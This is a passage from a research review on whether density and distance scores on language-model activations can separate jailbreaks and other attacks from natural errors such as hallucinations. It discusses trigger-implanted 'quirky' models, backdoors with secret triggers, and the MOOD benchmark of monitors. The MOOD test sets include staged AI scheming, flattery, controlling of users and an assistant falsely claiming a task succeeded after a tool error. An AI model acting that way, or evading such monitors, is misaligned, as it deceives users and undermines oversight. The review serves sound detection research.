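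### Failures implanted by fine-tuning

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of two-choice questions to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule when it named Bob. For example, under Bob's rule, a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, which gives the right answer for Tokyo but the wrong one for New York. Johnston and colleagues later reused this design.

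The researchers trained these failures into the model, and a name in the prompt triggers them, so they are not natural failures. They can stand in for natural failures only because nobody crafts the individual question to exploit a weakness. The substitution probably makes detection easier, because a model that has learned two ways of answering must carry some information about which one to use, whereas an innocent question about a birthday involves no such switch.

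Mallen and colleagues used the easiest quarter of Alice's questions as the reference set and tried to tell Bob's hardest quarter from Alice's. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the answers to Alice's easy questions. They joined the probes' outputs from all layers into one vector per question, fitted a Gaussian to those vectors, and scored new questions by Mahalanobis distance. With the two best kinds of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 over 11 of the tasks.

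A detector could score perfectly on this test just by recognising the word "Alice". The team therefore chose 16 Alice-like names, which call for correct answers, and 16 Bob-like names, which call for the faulty rule. The trusted set, used as the reference set, contains easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names, so it shares no names or questions with the trusted set.

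Some of the early success in detection came from the names. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the work, found that the original method did significantly worse when the names varied. Johnston and colleagues, from the same group, found that the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations also did worse, or at least no better, on every task but one.

In EleutherAI's tests with varied names, the best method that scored each question separately averaged 0.87 on Mistral 7B. The best batch method, which also uses the unlabelled test questions, averaged 0.94. It rescales the vectors so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction, then finds directions in which the test questions vary more than the trusted set does. If many Bob questions are displaced in the same way, they create such a direction, and displacement along it counts more towards the score.

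The test set suited the batch method because Bob questions were common and all followed one rule. In ordinary use, any one kind of failure would be much rarer, and a batch might contain too few examples to produce a detectable direction.

### Results by model and task

The same batch method averaged only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. The drop came from the tasks that don't involve arithmetic. Johnston and colleagues report each task's average AUROC across all their detectors.

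| Task | What Bob's rule goes by | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| City population | Whether the country is one of the ten most populous | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere | Whether the city lies east of Greenwich | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | Whether the second sentence has a negation word | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science quiz | Whether the answer appears in the supporting text | 0.52 | 0.42 |
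| Sentiment of a review | Whether the review has a word from a list of positive words | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Addition | Whether the first digit of the sum is one too high | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Four other arithmetic tasks | Other faulty rules | 0.88–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |

Every non-arithmetic average for Llama is below 0.8 and close to chance. Some of these results are weak evidence about detection. On the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. The population task was flawed in the same way as the science quiz, because its correct answers flipped between the easy and the hard questions.

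The sentiment task is the most informative. Both models did answer differently for the two kinds of name, but the average detector did no better than chance on either model. The best detector reached about 0.75. In its second update, EleutherAI calls the Llama results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. The group has since given the work a lower priority.

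More flexible density models did not help. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations averaged 0.74. Johnston and colleagues got 0.74 when they passed the activations through a normalizing flow before measuring the distance, and 0.73 and 0.74 with two scores based on a sparse autoencoder.

The flow's own density, the closest measure in these experiments to a true representation likelihood, averaged only 0.58. On the addition task it scored 0.48, while the distance computed on the same flow's outputs scored 0.99. EleutherAI had trained the flow on the original Llama model, so its density measured how unusual an activation was for that model, whereas the distance used a mean and covariance from the trusted questions. Fine-tuning or the quiz format had probably moved all the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned.

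### How far apart the two groups lay

The best explanation for which detectors worked was the distance between the two groups' representations. EleutherAI measured it as

*S* = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr Σ

where the two means are those of the Alice and Bob test questions at one layer, and tr Σ is the total variance of all the test questions together. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower values than Mistral.

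These thresholds are close to what the theory of distance scores predicts. In an idealised Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates, an *S* of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations, at which a distance score has an AUROC of only about 0.63. An *S* of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 20, which the score detects almost perfectly. A probe could still detect the smaller shift, so Llama's representations may have contained plenty of information about which rule was in use even when the shift was too small for a distance score to detect reliably.

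A detector can have a large *S* without responding to mistakes. Alice's and Bob's rules often give the same answer, and Bob's answer is then correct. On Mistral, the distance score had an average AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the two rules agreed and 0.79 where they disagreed. On Llama, the averages were 0.75 and 0.71. The detectors were at least as good at flagging Bob questions that the model answered correctly as those it answered incorrectly, so they were detecting the context or the procedure, whether or not it led to an error.

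A likelihood detector would correctly avoid classifying failures like those on the sentiment task as attacks, because they look ordinary. But failures like those on the arithmetic tasks stand out as much as many attacks do, so the detector would mistake them for attacks.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* also reports an experiment with real attacks, and describes adversarial images as relatively easy to detect with off-the-shelf techniques. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist attacks.

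An AUROC of 0.8 is lower than the 0.87 that the same kind of score averaged on Mistral's implanted failures, so the results don't support the conclusion that attacks look unusual while other failures don't. The experiments also used different kinds of model and input, and the team didn't test attacks designed to evade the detector.

### Why ordinary questions produce errors

Real errors don't need an implanted rule. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to match the distribution of its training text will make some errors even if that text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Take an equal mix of valid statements from the training distribution and false ones chosen at random, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements. Then

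error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares how much probability the model and the training distribution each give to the statements above the threshold. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because if there were a large gap, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the training loss.

The same bound holds for answers to questions. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.005. If the classifier misjudges 10% of the mix and δ is negligible, the model must get at least 19% of these questions wrong.

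The proof assumes that the questions people ask come from the same distribution as those in the training data, so it doesn't require unusual prompts. If a developer also drew the reference set from that distribution, the prompts that cause errors would be ordinary members of it, and there would be no general reason to expect a density detector to flag them.

Natural failures would not be a random sample of ordinary inputs. For example, models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in the training data. The errors concentrate on people whose birthdays appear once or not at all. A density detector might flag these unfamiliar names, but questions about obscure people can be common even if each person rarely comes up. If such questions make up a fifth of all questions, the detector learns to treat them as usual.

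Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as either right or wrong, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Whether an unfamiliar name leads to a false answer therefore depends partly on what developers reward, which a density fitted to prompts can't measure.

Some natural errors have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model fails partly because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which has little to do with how common the question is. They also list prompts that differ substantially from the training data as a frequent cause of errors. A density detector could well misclassify such natural prompts as attacks.

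### Errors about familiar and unfamiliar subjects

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors about familiar subjects look different from errors about unfamiliar ones. They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into sentences for a model to complete. Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 correctly.

Cheang and colleagues divided the errors by how much each depended on the subject of the sentence. If the model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, it is probably using a real association, since Obama and Chicago often appear together. It has no such association to use if it gives Portland as the birthplace of a little-known Brenda Johnston. To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the predicted next word changed. If it changed more than it did on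 average for correct answers, they called the error associated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Existing detectors, based on the model's internal states or its confidence, separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but associated errors with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69. The representations of associated errors largely overlapped with those of correct answers. Cheang and colleagues divided the errors using attention blocking, so some of this similarity results from the method. But they also found the similarity when they corrupted the representations of the subject and of the last token, which played no part in the division.

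Fine-tuning gave a similar result. After being trained to refuse questions that had led to errors while still answering those it had got right, the model refused 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones.

The shares of the two kinds of error vary with the popularity of the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 34% and 14%, so about three in ten errors were associated. If people mostly ask chatbots about well-known subjects, many of the errors they see will have representations much like those of correct answers.

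It is less clear whether unassociated errors would look unlikely, because they can differ from correct answers without being rare. They made up 60% of all the answers in this experiment. They would look unusual against a reference set of correct answers, but an attack detector uses a reference set of ordinary prompts, which would include many of them. In Llama's middle layers, the vectors for the subjects of unassociated errors were also about 5% shorter than those for correct answers. If shorter vectors lie closer to the reference mean, a detector that flags only low densities would rate these errors as more ordinary than correct answers. Cheang and colleagues did not fit a density, so these effects of the reference set and vector length are inferences.

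### Distance scores and poor answers

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) did measure distance in an older experiment, reported in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They wanted a system to withhold output that was likely to be bad. They fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news articles, averaged its vectors over all tokens of each article or summary, and fitted one Gaussian to the article averages and another to the summary averages. From the distance to each of these, they subtracted the distance to a background Gaussian fitted to general web text, as in the relative scores described earlier. Computing these scores required no examples of bad summaries.

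The score, computed from the input alone, separated BBC articles from Reddit stories and casual dialogues with AUROCs above 0.99, and from CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.83. To test whether it also recognised bad summaries, Ren and colleagues had people rate summaries of 100 texts from each of four sources. They measured agreement between the score and the ratings by rank correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

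| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.256 | 0.300 |

Across all four sources, distance predicted quality better than perplexity did, but within the BBC articles it barely predicted quality at all. Distance worked across sources because the model did worse on unfamiliar material, not because bad summaries of familiar material had unusual representations.

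Sorting adversarial prompts from natural failures requires the natural failures to look ordinary. A BBC article that the model summarises badly meets this requirement, but the model also tended to summarise CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Nobody wrote those articles to make the model fail, yet their distance score can be large because they come from a different source than the training data. A developer who treated a large distance as a sign of attack would blame an attacker for an error caused by using the model on the wrong publisher. Today's chatbots learn from far more varied text, so a change of publisher may matter less to them, but unfamiliar languages and file formats could have the same effect.

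More recent methods often learn from examples of errors, which makes their results harder to use here. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PALE, which uses a capable model, such as Claude, to write both truthful and made-up answers to a set of questions. The method fits one Gaussian to the representations of each kind of answer, and scores a new answer by comparing its distances to the two Gaussians. With a Llama model, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.85 on three sets of questions, but 0.58 on a fourth, where plain perplexity reached 0.70.

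PALE's score is therefore contrastive and doesn't measure how unlikely a representation is. A version that uses only the truthful answers comes closest to a one-class density. The full method improved on it by an average of 11.7% on one set of questions. Since the full method scored 0.73 there with Llama, the truthful-only version probably scored between 0.61 and 0.66, so wrong answers looked only slightly unusual. This test is imperfect because Li and colleagues keep only the five directions in which the vectors vary most, and unusual inputs may stand out in the others. The vectors also represent the question and the answer together, so it is hard to tell from the score whether the prompt alone was unusual.

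Other detectors use labels instead of density. *Grounding Probes* (2026) fits a logistic regression to representations of responses labelled for whether they contain a hallucination. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses 50 labelled examples to find a direction meant to separate right answers from wrong ones. It reports a "modest but consistent" difference between the average positions of right and wrong answers along that direction in a small Qwen model. If labels yield only a modest separation, a density score fitted without examples of errors is unlikely to do much better on the same vectors.

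Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They tested 46 scores, including some Mahalanobis distances, on three models and four tasks, such as answering short factual questions and summarising a supplied text. The relationship between the scores and hallucination varied widely with the task and the model, and was often weak. They fitted the distances to 1,000 training examples per task, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the smaller models' vectors, so a poor covariance estimate could partly explain any weak result for distance.

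### Failures that appear only sometimes

All these experiments label each answer as right or wrong, but the same prompt can produce both kinds, because chatbots usually choose each word partly at random. If a prompt fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in five attempts, and about a 78% chance in 150.

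Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failures go unseen when each prompt is run only a few times. They gave two models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each, and counted unsafe responses as failures. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, that number rose from 84 to 290.

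Some of these failures are probably labelling errors. An automated judge assessed the responses, and a human reviewer who checked 200 of them rejected about a fifth of the failures the judge had reported. Across 150 attempts, even a rare mistake by the judge can make a safe prompt look like it fails. The prompts also come from a benchmark for harmful requests, so they aren't strictly natural failures, although the problem of chance applies equally to innocent questions.

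A prompt that only sometimes causes a failure has the same representation each time, because the model processes the prompt before it generates any of the answer. A likelihood score for the prompt is therefore the same for failed and successful attempts. If half of all prompts fail 10% of the time and the other half never fail, even a score that separates the two halves perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.76 for predicting which responses are bad, since most responses to the risky prompts are fine. Scores that include the response avoid this limit, but they can't be computed until the model has begun to answer.

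Broadwater and Broadwater also tried to predict hidden failures, meaning prompts that would fail only in the longer run of attempts. They trained a classifier on the results of the first five attempts, using features of the text and vectors from a separate embedding model. Among the prompts that had not yet failed, the 10% it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. For Qwen, simply ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did almost as well.

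Failing prompts therefore tended to resemble other failing prompts, but that doesn't make them unusual. A cluster of them can lie among the reference prompts, where every one would get a normal density score. The experiment didn't use the models' own representations, so it doesn't show how likely those were.

Rewording a prompt can also make a failure disappear. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right when the question is reworded from those that recur however it is worded. The failing and successful wordings have different representations, so a density score could in principle be lower for the failing one, but both may be ordinary ways to ask the question.

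The way known failures are collected affects how often the recorded prompts cause the model to fail. An attacker who retries a prompt until the model fails will record prompts that cause failures only occasionally, while a developer who tests each ordinary prompt once will mostly record those that cause failures often. A detector that appears to separate attacks from natural failures in such a collection might partly be separating prompts by how often they cause failures.

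## Studies that compare adversarial and natural failures directly

Comparing an attack score from one study with an error score from another is not very informative, because the models, reference sets and measures all differ. A few researchers have applied the same measure to both kinds of failure, or to something close to them. None has compared the representation likelihood of attacks with that of natural failures on the same task, which is the comparison needed to tell the two apart.

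### Clean and adversarial runs of the same task

In *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask whether one set of internal measures can describe both ordinary reasoning failures and failures caused by adversarial prompts. They record a model's activations while it writes an answer. At each step, linear probes score seven functions: binding the premises, retrieving knowledge, combining it, computing, tracking rules, committing to an answer and checking it. The first five count as support for the answer.

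These scores feed into a process-deviation score, which averages five terms between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄ + *r*₅) / 5

The term *r*₁ is 1 if the model commits to an answer before support for it appears, and 0 otherwise. *r*₂ rises as commitment comes earlier relative to support, *r*₃ as the dominant function changes more often, *r*₄ as checking comes later, and *r*₅ as checking gets weaker relative to commitment. A run with *r*₁ = 1 and 0.5 for each of the other terms would score 0.6.

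To study clean failures, the team tested four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 12,000 questions from nine public benchmarks. The ratio of checking to commitment averaged 4.17 in correct runs and 1.07 in wrong ones, and was also lower in wrong runs on four models from other families or designs. The results for the composite score are less clear. Ding and colleagues report that wrong runs scored higher at every model size, but their robustness check gives a difference of −0.022, meaning wrong runs scored lower. With random weights on the five terms, the difference ranged from −0.107 to 0.061. The comparison is also partly circular, because the probes' training labels depended in part on whether the output was right.

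For adversarial failures, the three smaller models each received 500 reasoning pairs and 300 safety pairs. Each pair has a clean prompt and a version with misleading text, such as a false premise, a wrong draft calculation or an instruction not to check. In the safety pairs, the text puts jailbreak-style pressure on the model to comply with a harmful request. A pair flips if the model succeeds on the clean version and fails on the adversarial one. The table gives the number of flips, calculated from the published rates, and the largest difference between flipped and non-flipped pairs, in standard deviations.

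| Model | Reasoning flips (of 500) | Strongest difference | Safety flips (of 300) | Strongest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31 | 3.18 | 67 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9 | 2.98 | 44 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 3.13 | 38 | 0.64 |

If the measures were Gaussian with equal spread, a difference of 3 would give an AUROC of about 0.98, and a difference of 0.64 would give 0.68. But each difference comes from the strongest of many measures, and the largest differences come from the smallest groups, so chance has probably inflated them. The measures also failed to identify which function an attack was meant to disrupt. That function showed the largest change in 15% to 17% of cases, while guessing among the seven functions would be right in 14%.

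These comparisons are between adversarial failures and clean successes, or between flipped and non-flipped pairs, but never between adversarial failures and clean failures. A large internal change in a flipped pair may reflect only the change from a right answer to a wrong one. Most of the non-flipped pairs could not change this way, because the model had not succeeded on the clean version of 73% to 82% of the reasoning questions.

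For the same reason, many of the adversarial failures may not have been caused by the attack. The smallest model failed on 170 of the 500 adversarial reasoning prompts, but it had succeeded on the clean version of only 31 of those 170.

The pairing usefully controls for topic, but not for length or template, because only the adversarial version contains the extra text. Ding and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of failure share a coordinate system but not a single route. The shared coordinate system is guaranteed, because the seven probes score every run. A more informative test would compare the flips with wrong answers to clean questions from the same benchmarks.

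### One method for jailbreaks, hallucinations and backdoors

*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies one detection method to jailbreaks, hallucinations and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training). The method measures how strongly neurons in selected layers respond and how many become active. A small classifier then labels the input normal or abnormal. Average accuracy was 97.4% for jailbreaks, 82.7% for hallucinations and 92.0% for backdoors.

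A detector with only two labels can't tell the failure types apart. In the analysis that motivates the method, Zhou and colleagues compare each type with its own normal inputs, using 400 pairs per type: jailbreaks with normal requests, wrong answers with right ones, and poisoned inputs with clean ones. In one set of Llama-2-7B's representations, the average distance between a jailbreak and a normal request was 0.333, twice the average distance between two normal requests. Telling adversarial failures from natural ones depends instead on the distance between jailbreaks and hallucinations.

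The accuracies don't show that jailbreaks are more unusual than hallucinations, because the comparisons differ in difficulty. The paper's example of a normal request asks for a tutorial on making a website, while its example of an attack asks for a tutorial on making a bomb and ends with an adversarial suffix. The two prompts differ in topic, length and template, and a classifier could use any of these differences. Right and wrong answers to factual questions probably differ less.

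The method is also a supervised probe that uses examples of abnormal behaviour even to choose which layers to read, so its accuracy is weak evidence about how well likelihood would separate adversarial from natural failures.

Zhou and colleagues point out that people can induce hallucinations on purpose with a deceptive context. Calling an output a hallucination therefore doesn't establish whether the input was adversarial, which depends on where it came from. A study that compares jailbreaks with hallucinations varies both the outcome and the origin of the input, so it can't show which one produced a difference.

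### Attacks and other misbehaviour in one benchmark

Derya and Sunar, in *Revisiting JBShield*, mention a benchmark called MAAD, which covers seven failure modes and on which Mahalanobis distance is the best baseline overall. MAAD appears to have become MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which is by the same four researchers and also covers seven failure modes. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, use MOOD to test monitors that read whole conversations, including the chatbot's replies.

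They train a guard model to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones, leaving all seven failure modes out of its training data. They then fit a Gaussian to the guard's last-token vectors on safe conversations. A new conversation's score is the guard's score plus a fixed weight times the conversation's Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. The threshold flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table gives the share of each test set that the monitors flagged with a guard built on Gemma 2 9B.

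| Test set | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis distance | Guard + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Scheming against the user | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% |
| Deception about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
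| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% | 10.9% |

Feng and colleagues report that the distance raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, but those averages include a set of unsafe conversations like those in the training data. Over the seven new failure modes alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 38.1%.

In all six guards, adding the distance improved detection of jailbreaks the most, by 9 to 22 percentage points. This is some evidence that attacks are more unusual than the other failures, but the guards also had more room to improve on jailbreaks. With Gemma 2 9B, the gain for jailbreaks equalled 34% of those the guard alone had missed, compared with 29% for conversations about controlling the user. With the largest Qwen model, the gain as a share of missed cases was smaller for jailbreaks (33%) than for those conversations (45%).

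Conversations with tool use and code may look unusual despite the low recall on them, because the total adds the guard score to the weighted distance. If the weight is 0.1 and the threshold is 5, a conversation with a guard score of 0 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 6, which is over the threshold. One with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 80 gets only 4, although it is more unusual. When the team plotted the vectors of the largest Qwen guard, the tool and code conversations lay farthest from the line formed by familiar conversations. Recall for the distance alone would settle whether they look unusual, but the team reports recall only for the distance combined with a guard.

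How well the distance detects jailbreaks also depends on the guard's safety training. When the distance was computed from the last-token vectors of the original Gemma model, average recall was 39.4%, barely better than the guard alone. The jailbreaks therefore stood out much more clearly in the model trained on labelled unsafe conversations.

The six sets without jailbreaks are not natural failures of the kind that sorting requires. For scheming, flattery and control, the researchers paired prompts like those in the training data with staged bad replies. A score based on the prompt alone would find almost nothing, because the prompts are ordinary by design. Some of the prompts are also provocations, such as a user asking how many people the chatbot has murdered. The tool and code sets are closer to accidental failures, but they were also assembled for a test rather than collected from real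 use. In one conversation, a user asks for a playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready.

Feng and colleagues checked that the lengths and reading levels of their test conversations overlapped considerably with those of the training data. This rules out a trivial detector based on length, but overlapping lengths can still differ moderately, and such a difference could contribute to a gap.

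### Shared mechanisms

Jailbreaks and hallucinations might also be hard to separate because they involve the same parts of the model. In *ARREST*, Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026) argue that both arise from "representational misalignment". They cite earlier work suggesting that certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, help keep a model both factually accurate and safe. Their own experiments correct activations but don't measure whether jailbreaks and hallucinations involve the same heads.

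They define misalignment as the difference between a model's activations and those of a better-behaved reference. For factual errors, the reference is the same model prompted with the correct answer. For safety failures, it is a version of the model trained to refuse harmful requests. The activations in almost any failure would differ from those of such a reference, so the definition can't establish that the failures share a cause.

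Dasgupta and colleagues then train a separate network to correct each kind of failure. On Llama-2-7B, factual accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14% to 47%, and the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 84% to 46%. The requests seem to be plain ones given to a model without safety training, so they may not involve an attack. Testing the factual corrector on the harmful requests would give better evidence about whether the failures share a mechanism than the success of two separate correctors does.

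Other studies have each located attention heads linked to one kind of failure. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) finds that hallucinations in models that read both images and text come with consistent shifts in a subset of heads. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) finds that a small subset of heads in Llama-2-7B, mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27, has most of the influence on a type of jailbreak. Disabling some heads raised the attack's success rate, and disabling others lowered it.

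To test for overlap, someone would have to make both lists of heads for the same model. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average, and even two shared heads would be notable. But some heads matter for nearly everything a model does, and these could appear on both lists. A third list, made from ordinary correct answers, would show whether the shared heads had anything to do with failure.

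MOOD offers indirect evidence that jailbreaks and scheming have something in common that a classifier can learn. When Feng and colleagues added jailbreaks to the guard's training data, its recall on scheming rose in all six models, from 37% to 58% in Gemma 2 9B but only from 42% to 43% in Gemma 2 27B. However, the researchers warn that some of their test sets simply resemble each other.

An attack and an innocent question could cause errors through the same attention heads while only the attack had an unusual representation, so a shared mechanism wouldn't show whether likelihood can tell them apart. Sharing a mechanism would matter more for scores computed during the answer, when the failure is already under way, than for scores computed from the prompt.

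### How other differences can create a gap

Suppose a detector flags 60% of long prompts and 5% of short ones, whether they are attacks or natural failures. If 90% of the attacks and 10% of the natural failures are long, it will flag 54.5% of the attacks and 10.5% of the natural failures. The detector seems to separate the two fairly well, but within each length group it does no better than guessing. Differences in topic, language or template can have the same effect.

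The language of a conversation can greatly affect whether the monitor flags it. In the Swahili test, adding the distance made the monitor flag 98.4% of harmless conversations, a higher share than it flagged of the jailbreaks. After Feng and colleagues added just 20 harmless Swahili examples to the reference set, the figure fell to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall on the failures. This makes it more likely that Derya and Sunar's perfect detection of Zulu attacks came from detecting the language rather than the attacks. It also shows that a few examples can greatly reduce these false alarms once a developer knows which language is missing.

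Comparisons that use jailbreak templates need a separate control for the template. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests, both with and without jailbreak templates, so it can't succeed just by recognising the template. Harmless questions in the attacks' own templates would provide the same control for a likelihood detector.

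Differences in topic complicate the comparison because adversarial prompts and natural failures usually come from different datasets. If the attacks ask about weapons and the natural failures are questions about birthdays that the model answers wrongly, a reference set with few questions about weapons would make the attacks look unusual. Including plain requests about weapons as controls would show how much of the gap in likelihood comes from topic.

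The result can also depend on whether the attacks succeeded. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) compares harmful requests with their adversarial versions only where the attack worked, so failed attempts can't influence the average shift. But this selection may favour certain requests. When Derya and Sunar optimised attacks against their own detector as well as the model, the best method succeeded on 7% of requests. The successful searches took 181 steps on average, against about 515 for all searches, and Derya and Sunar think those requests were closer to harmless ones from the start. Successful attacks could therefore look ordinary partly because of the original requests.

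### A comparison that would isolate the effect

A better study would begin with natural failures from real use. For example, a company's staff might ask a chatbot that outsiders can't reach about historical figures, and it might get the birthdays of some obscure people wrong. For the adversarial case, an attacker would take a question about someone whose birthday the model knows and add a fluent sentence containing a false date, which the model then repeats. Both prompts ask for a birthday in the same language and lead to a wrong date, so they match in task and outcome.

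The adversarial prompt still has an extra sentence and concerns a better-known person than the natural one. Choosing different questions can't fully remove the difference in familiarity, because an attack can cause a failure only on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly, and these tend to be about better-known people. Familiarity may affect the score, since Cheang and colleagues found that many errors about unfamiliar subjects have distinctive representations.

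The researcher can measure both differences with two controls, by also scoring the question about the well-known person once without the extra sentence and once with a sentence of the same length that gives the true date. Suppose these are the average unusualness scores.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Well-known person, no extra sentence | 5.0 |
| Well-known person, true sentence | 7.0 |
| Well-known person, false sentence (the attack) | 7.5 |
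| Obscure person, no extra sentence (the natural failure) | 6.0 |

The attack scores 1.5 points higher than the natural failure. The extra sentence adds 2 points to the gap and the false date adds 0.5, while the obscure person's unfamiliarity subtracts 1. Most of the attack's apparent effect therefore comes from adding any sentence at all. A developer could still use this effect as a clue, but the detector would also flag natural failures on prompts with extra background information.

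The attacks should include both optimised suffixes and fluent prompts with the same range of perplexity as the natural failures, with results reported separately for each type. Unsuccessful attacks belong in a separate group, because the task is to sort prompts that cause failures. The researcher should also run every prompt several times, to match attacks and natural failures on how often they cause the model to fail. Harmless prompts in rare languages, encodings and unusual formats would show how often the detector misclassifies unfamiliar inputs as attacks.

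The researcher would fix the reference set, layer, token position and threshold before scoring any failures. The threshold might be the score that 1% of held-out ordinary prompts exceed. The researcher would report recall and false-positive rates separately for sorting and for spotting, with a separate false-positive rate for the unusual harmless prompts.

Existing studies meet parts of this design.

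| Part of the design | Closest study | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Ding and colleagues | A comparison of adversarial failures with natural ones |
| Same outcome | None of the studies above | Attacks and natural failures that produce the same kind of error |
| Natural failures from real use | None of the studies above | The failures themselves |
| Fluent attacks | Ding and colleagues, with misleading text | Matched perplexity and a likelihood score |
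| Unusual harmless controls | Feng and colleagues, with Swahili | Other languages, encodings and formats |
| Thresholds fixed beforehand | Feng and colleagues, without using the new failure modes | Separate safe conversations for setting the threshold and for measuring false positives |

The study would also need many more failures than the 9 to 31 reasoning flips that Ding and colleagues had per model. Even if a detector flagged none of 100 natural failures, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 natural failures, none of them flagged, and about 300 more for each language or task type that needs its own guarantee.

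## Evidence from ordinary user traffic

A matched experiment could show whether likelihood separates attacks from natural failures, but not how many false alarms a detector would raise on ordinary traffic, which includes typing errors, pasted code and questions in dozens of languages. The most direct way to measure the false alarms would be to fit a density to a chat model's own representations of logged conversations and count how many later conversations it wrongly flags. Nobody appears to have published this test, so the available evidence comes from detectors that share some features with a detector of this kind.

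### Thresholds set on real conversations

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) looked for backdoors in five language models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. One of the scores they tried measures the length of the difference between the model's activations and those of its version from before this training, both taken at the middle layer just before the answer begins.

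The threshold for this activation-difference score came from ordinary use, as a density detector's would, although the score is neither a density nor a probe. Zhong and Raghunathan set the threshold at the 98th percentile of scores on 5,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The score flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of the WildChat prompts, depending on the model, and 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that did not contain the trigger. In three of the five models, it flagged harmful prompts more often without the trigger than with it (72% versus 12% in one model). Training had taught the models both to refuse harmful prompts and to obey the trigger, and the score can't show which caused a large difference.

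A density fitted to real traffic could have a similar problem. Harmful requests made up half of Derya and Sunar's reference set, but they would be a much smaller share of a random sample of chat logs, so the density might assign a low likelihood to blunt harmful requests.

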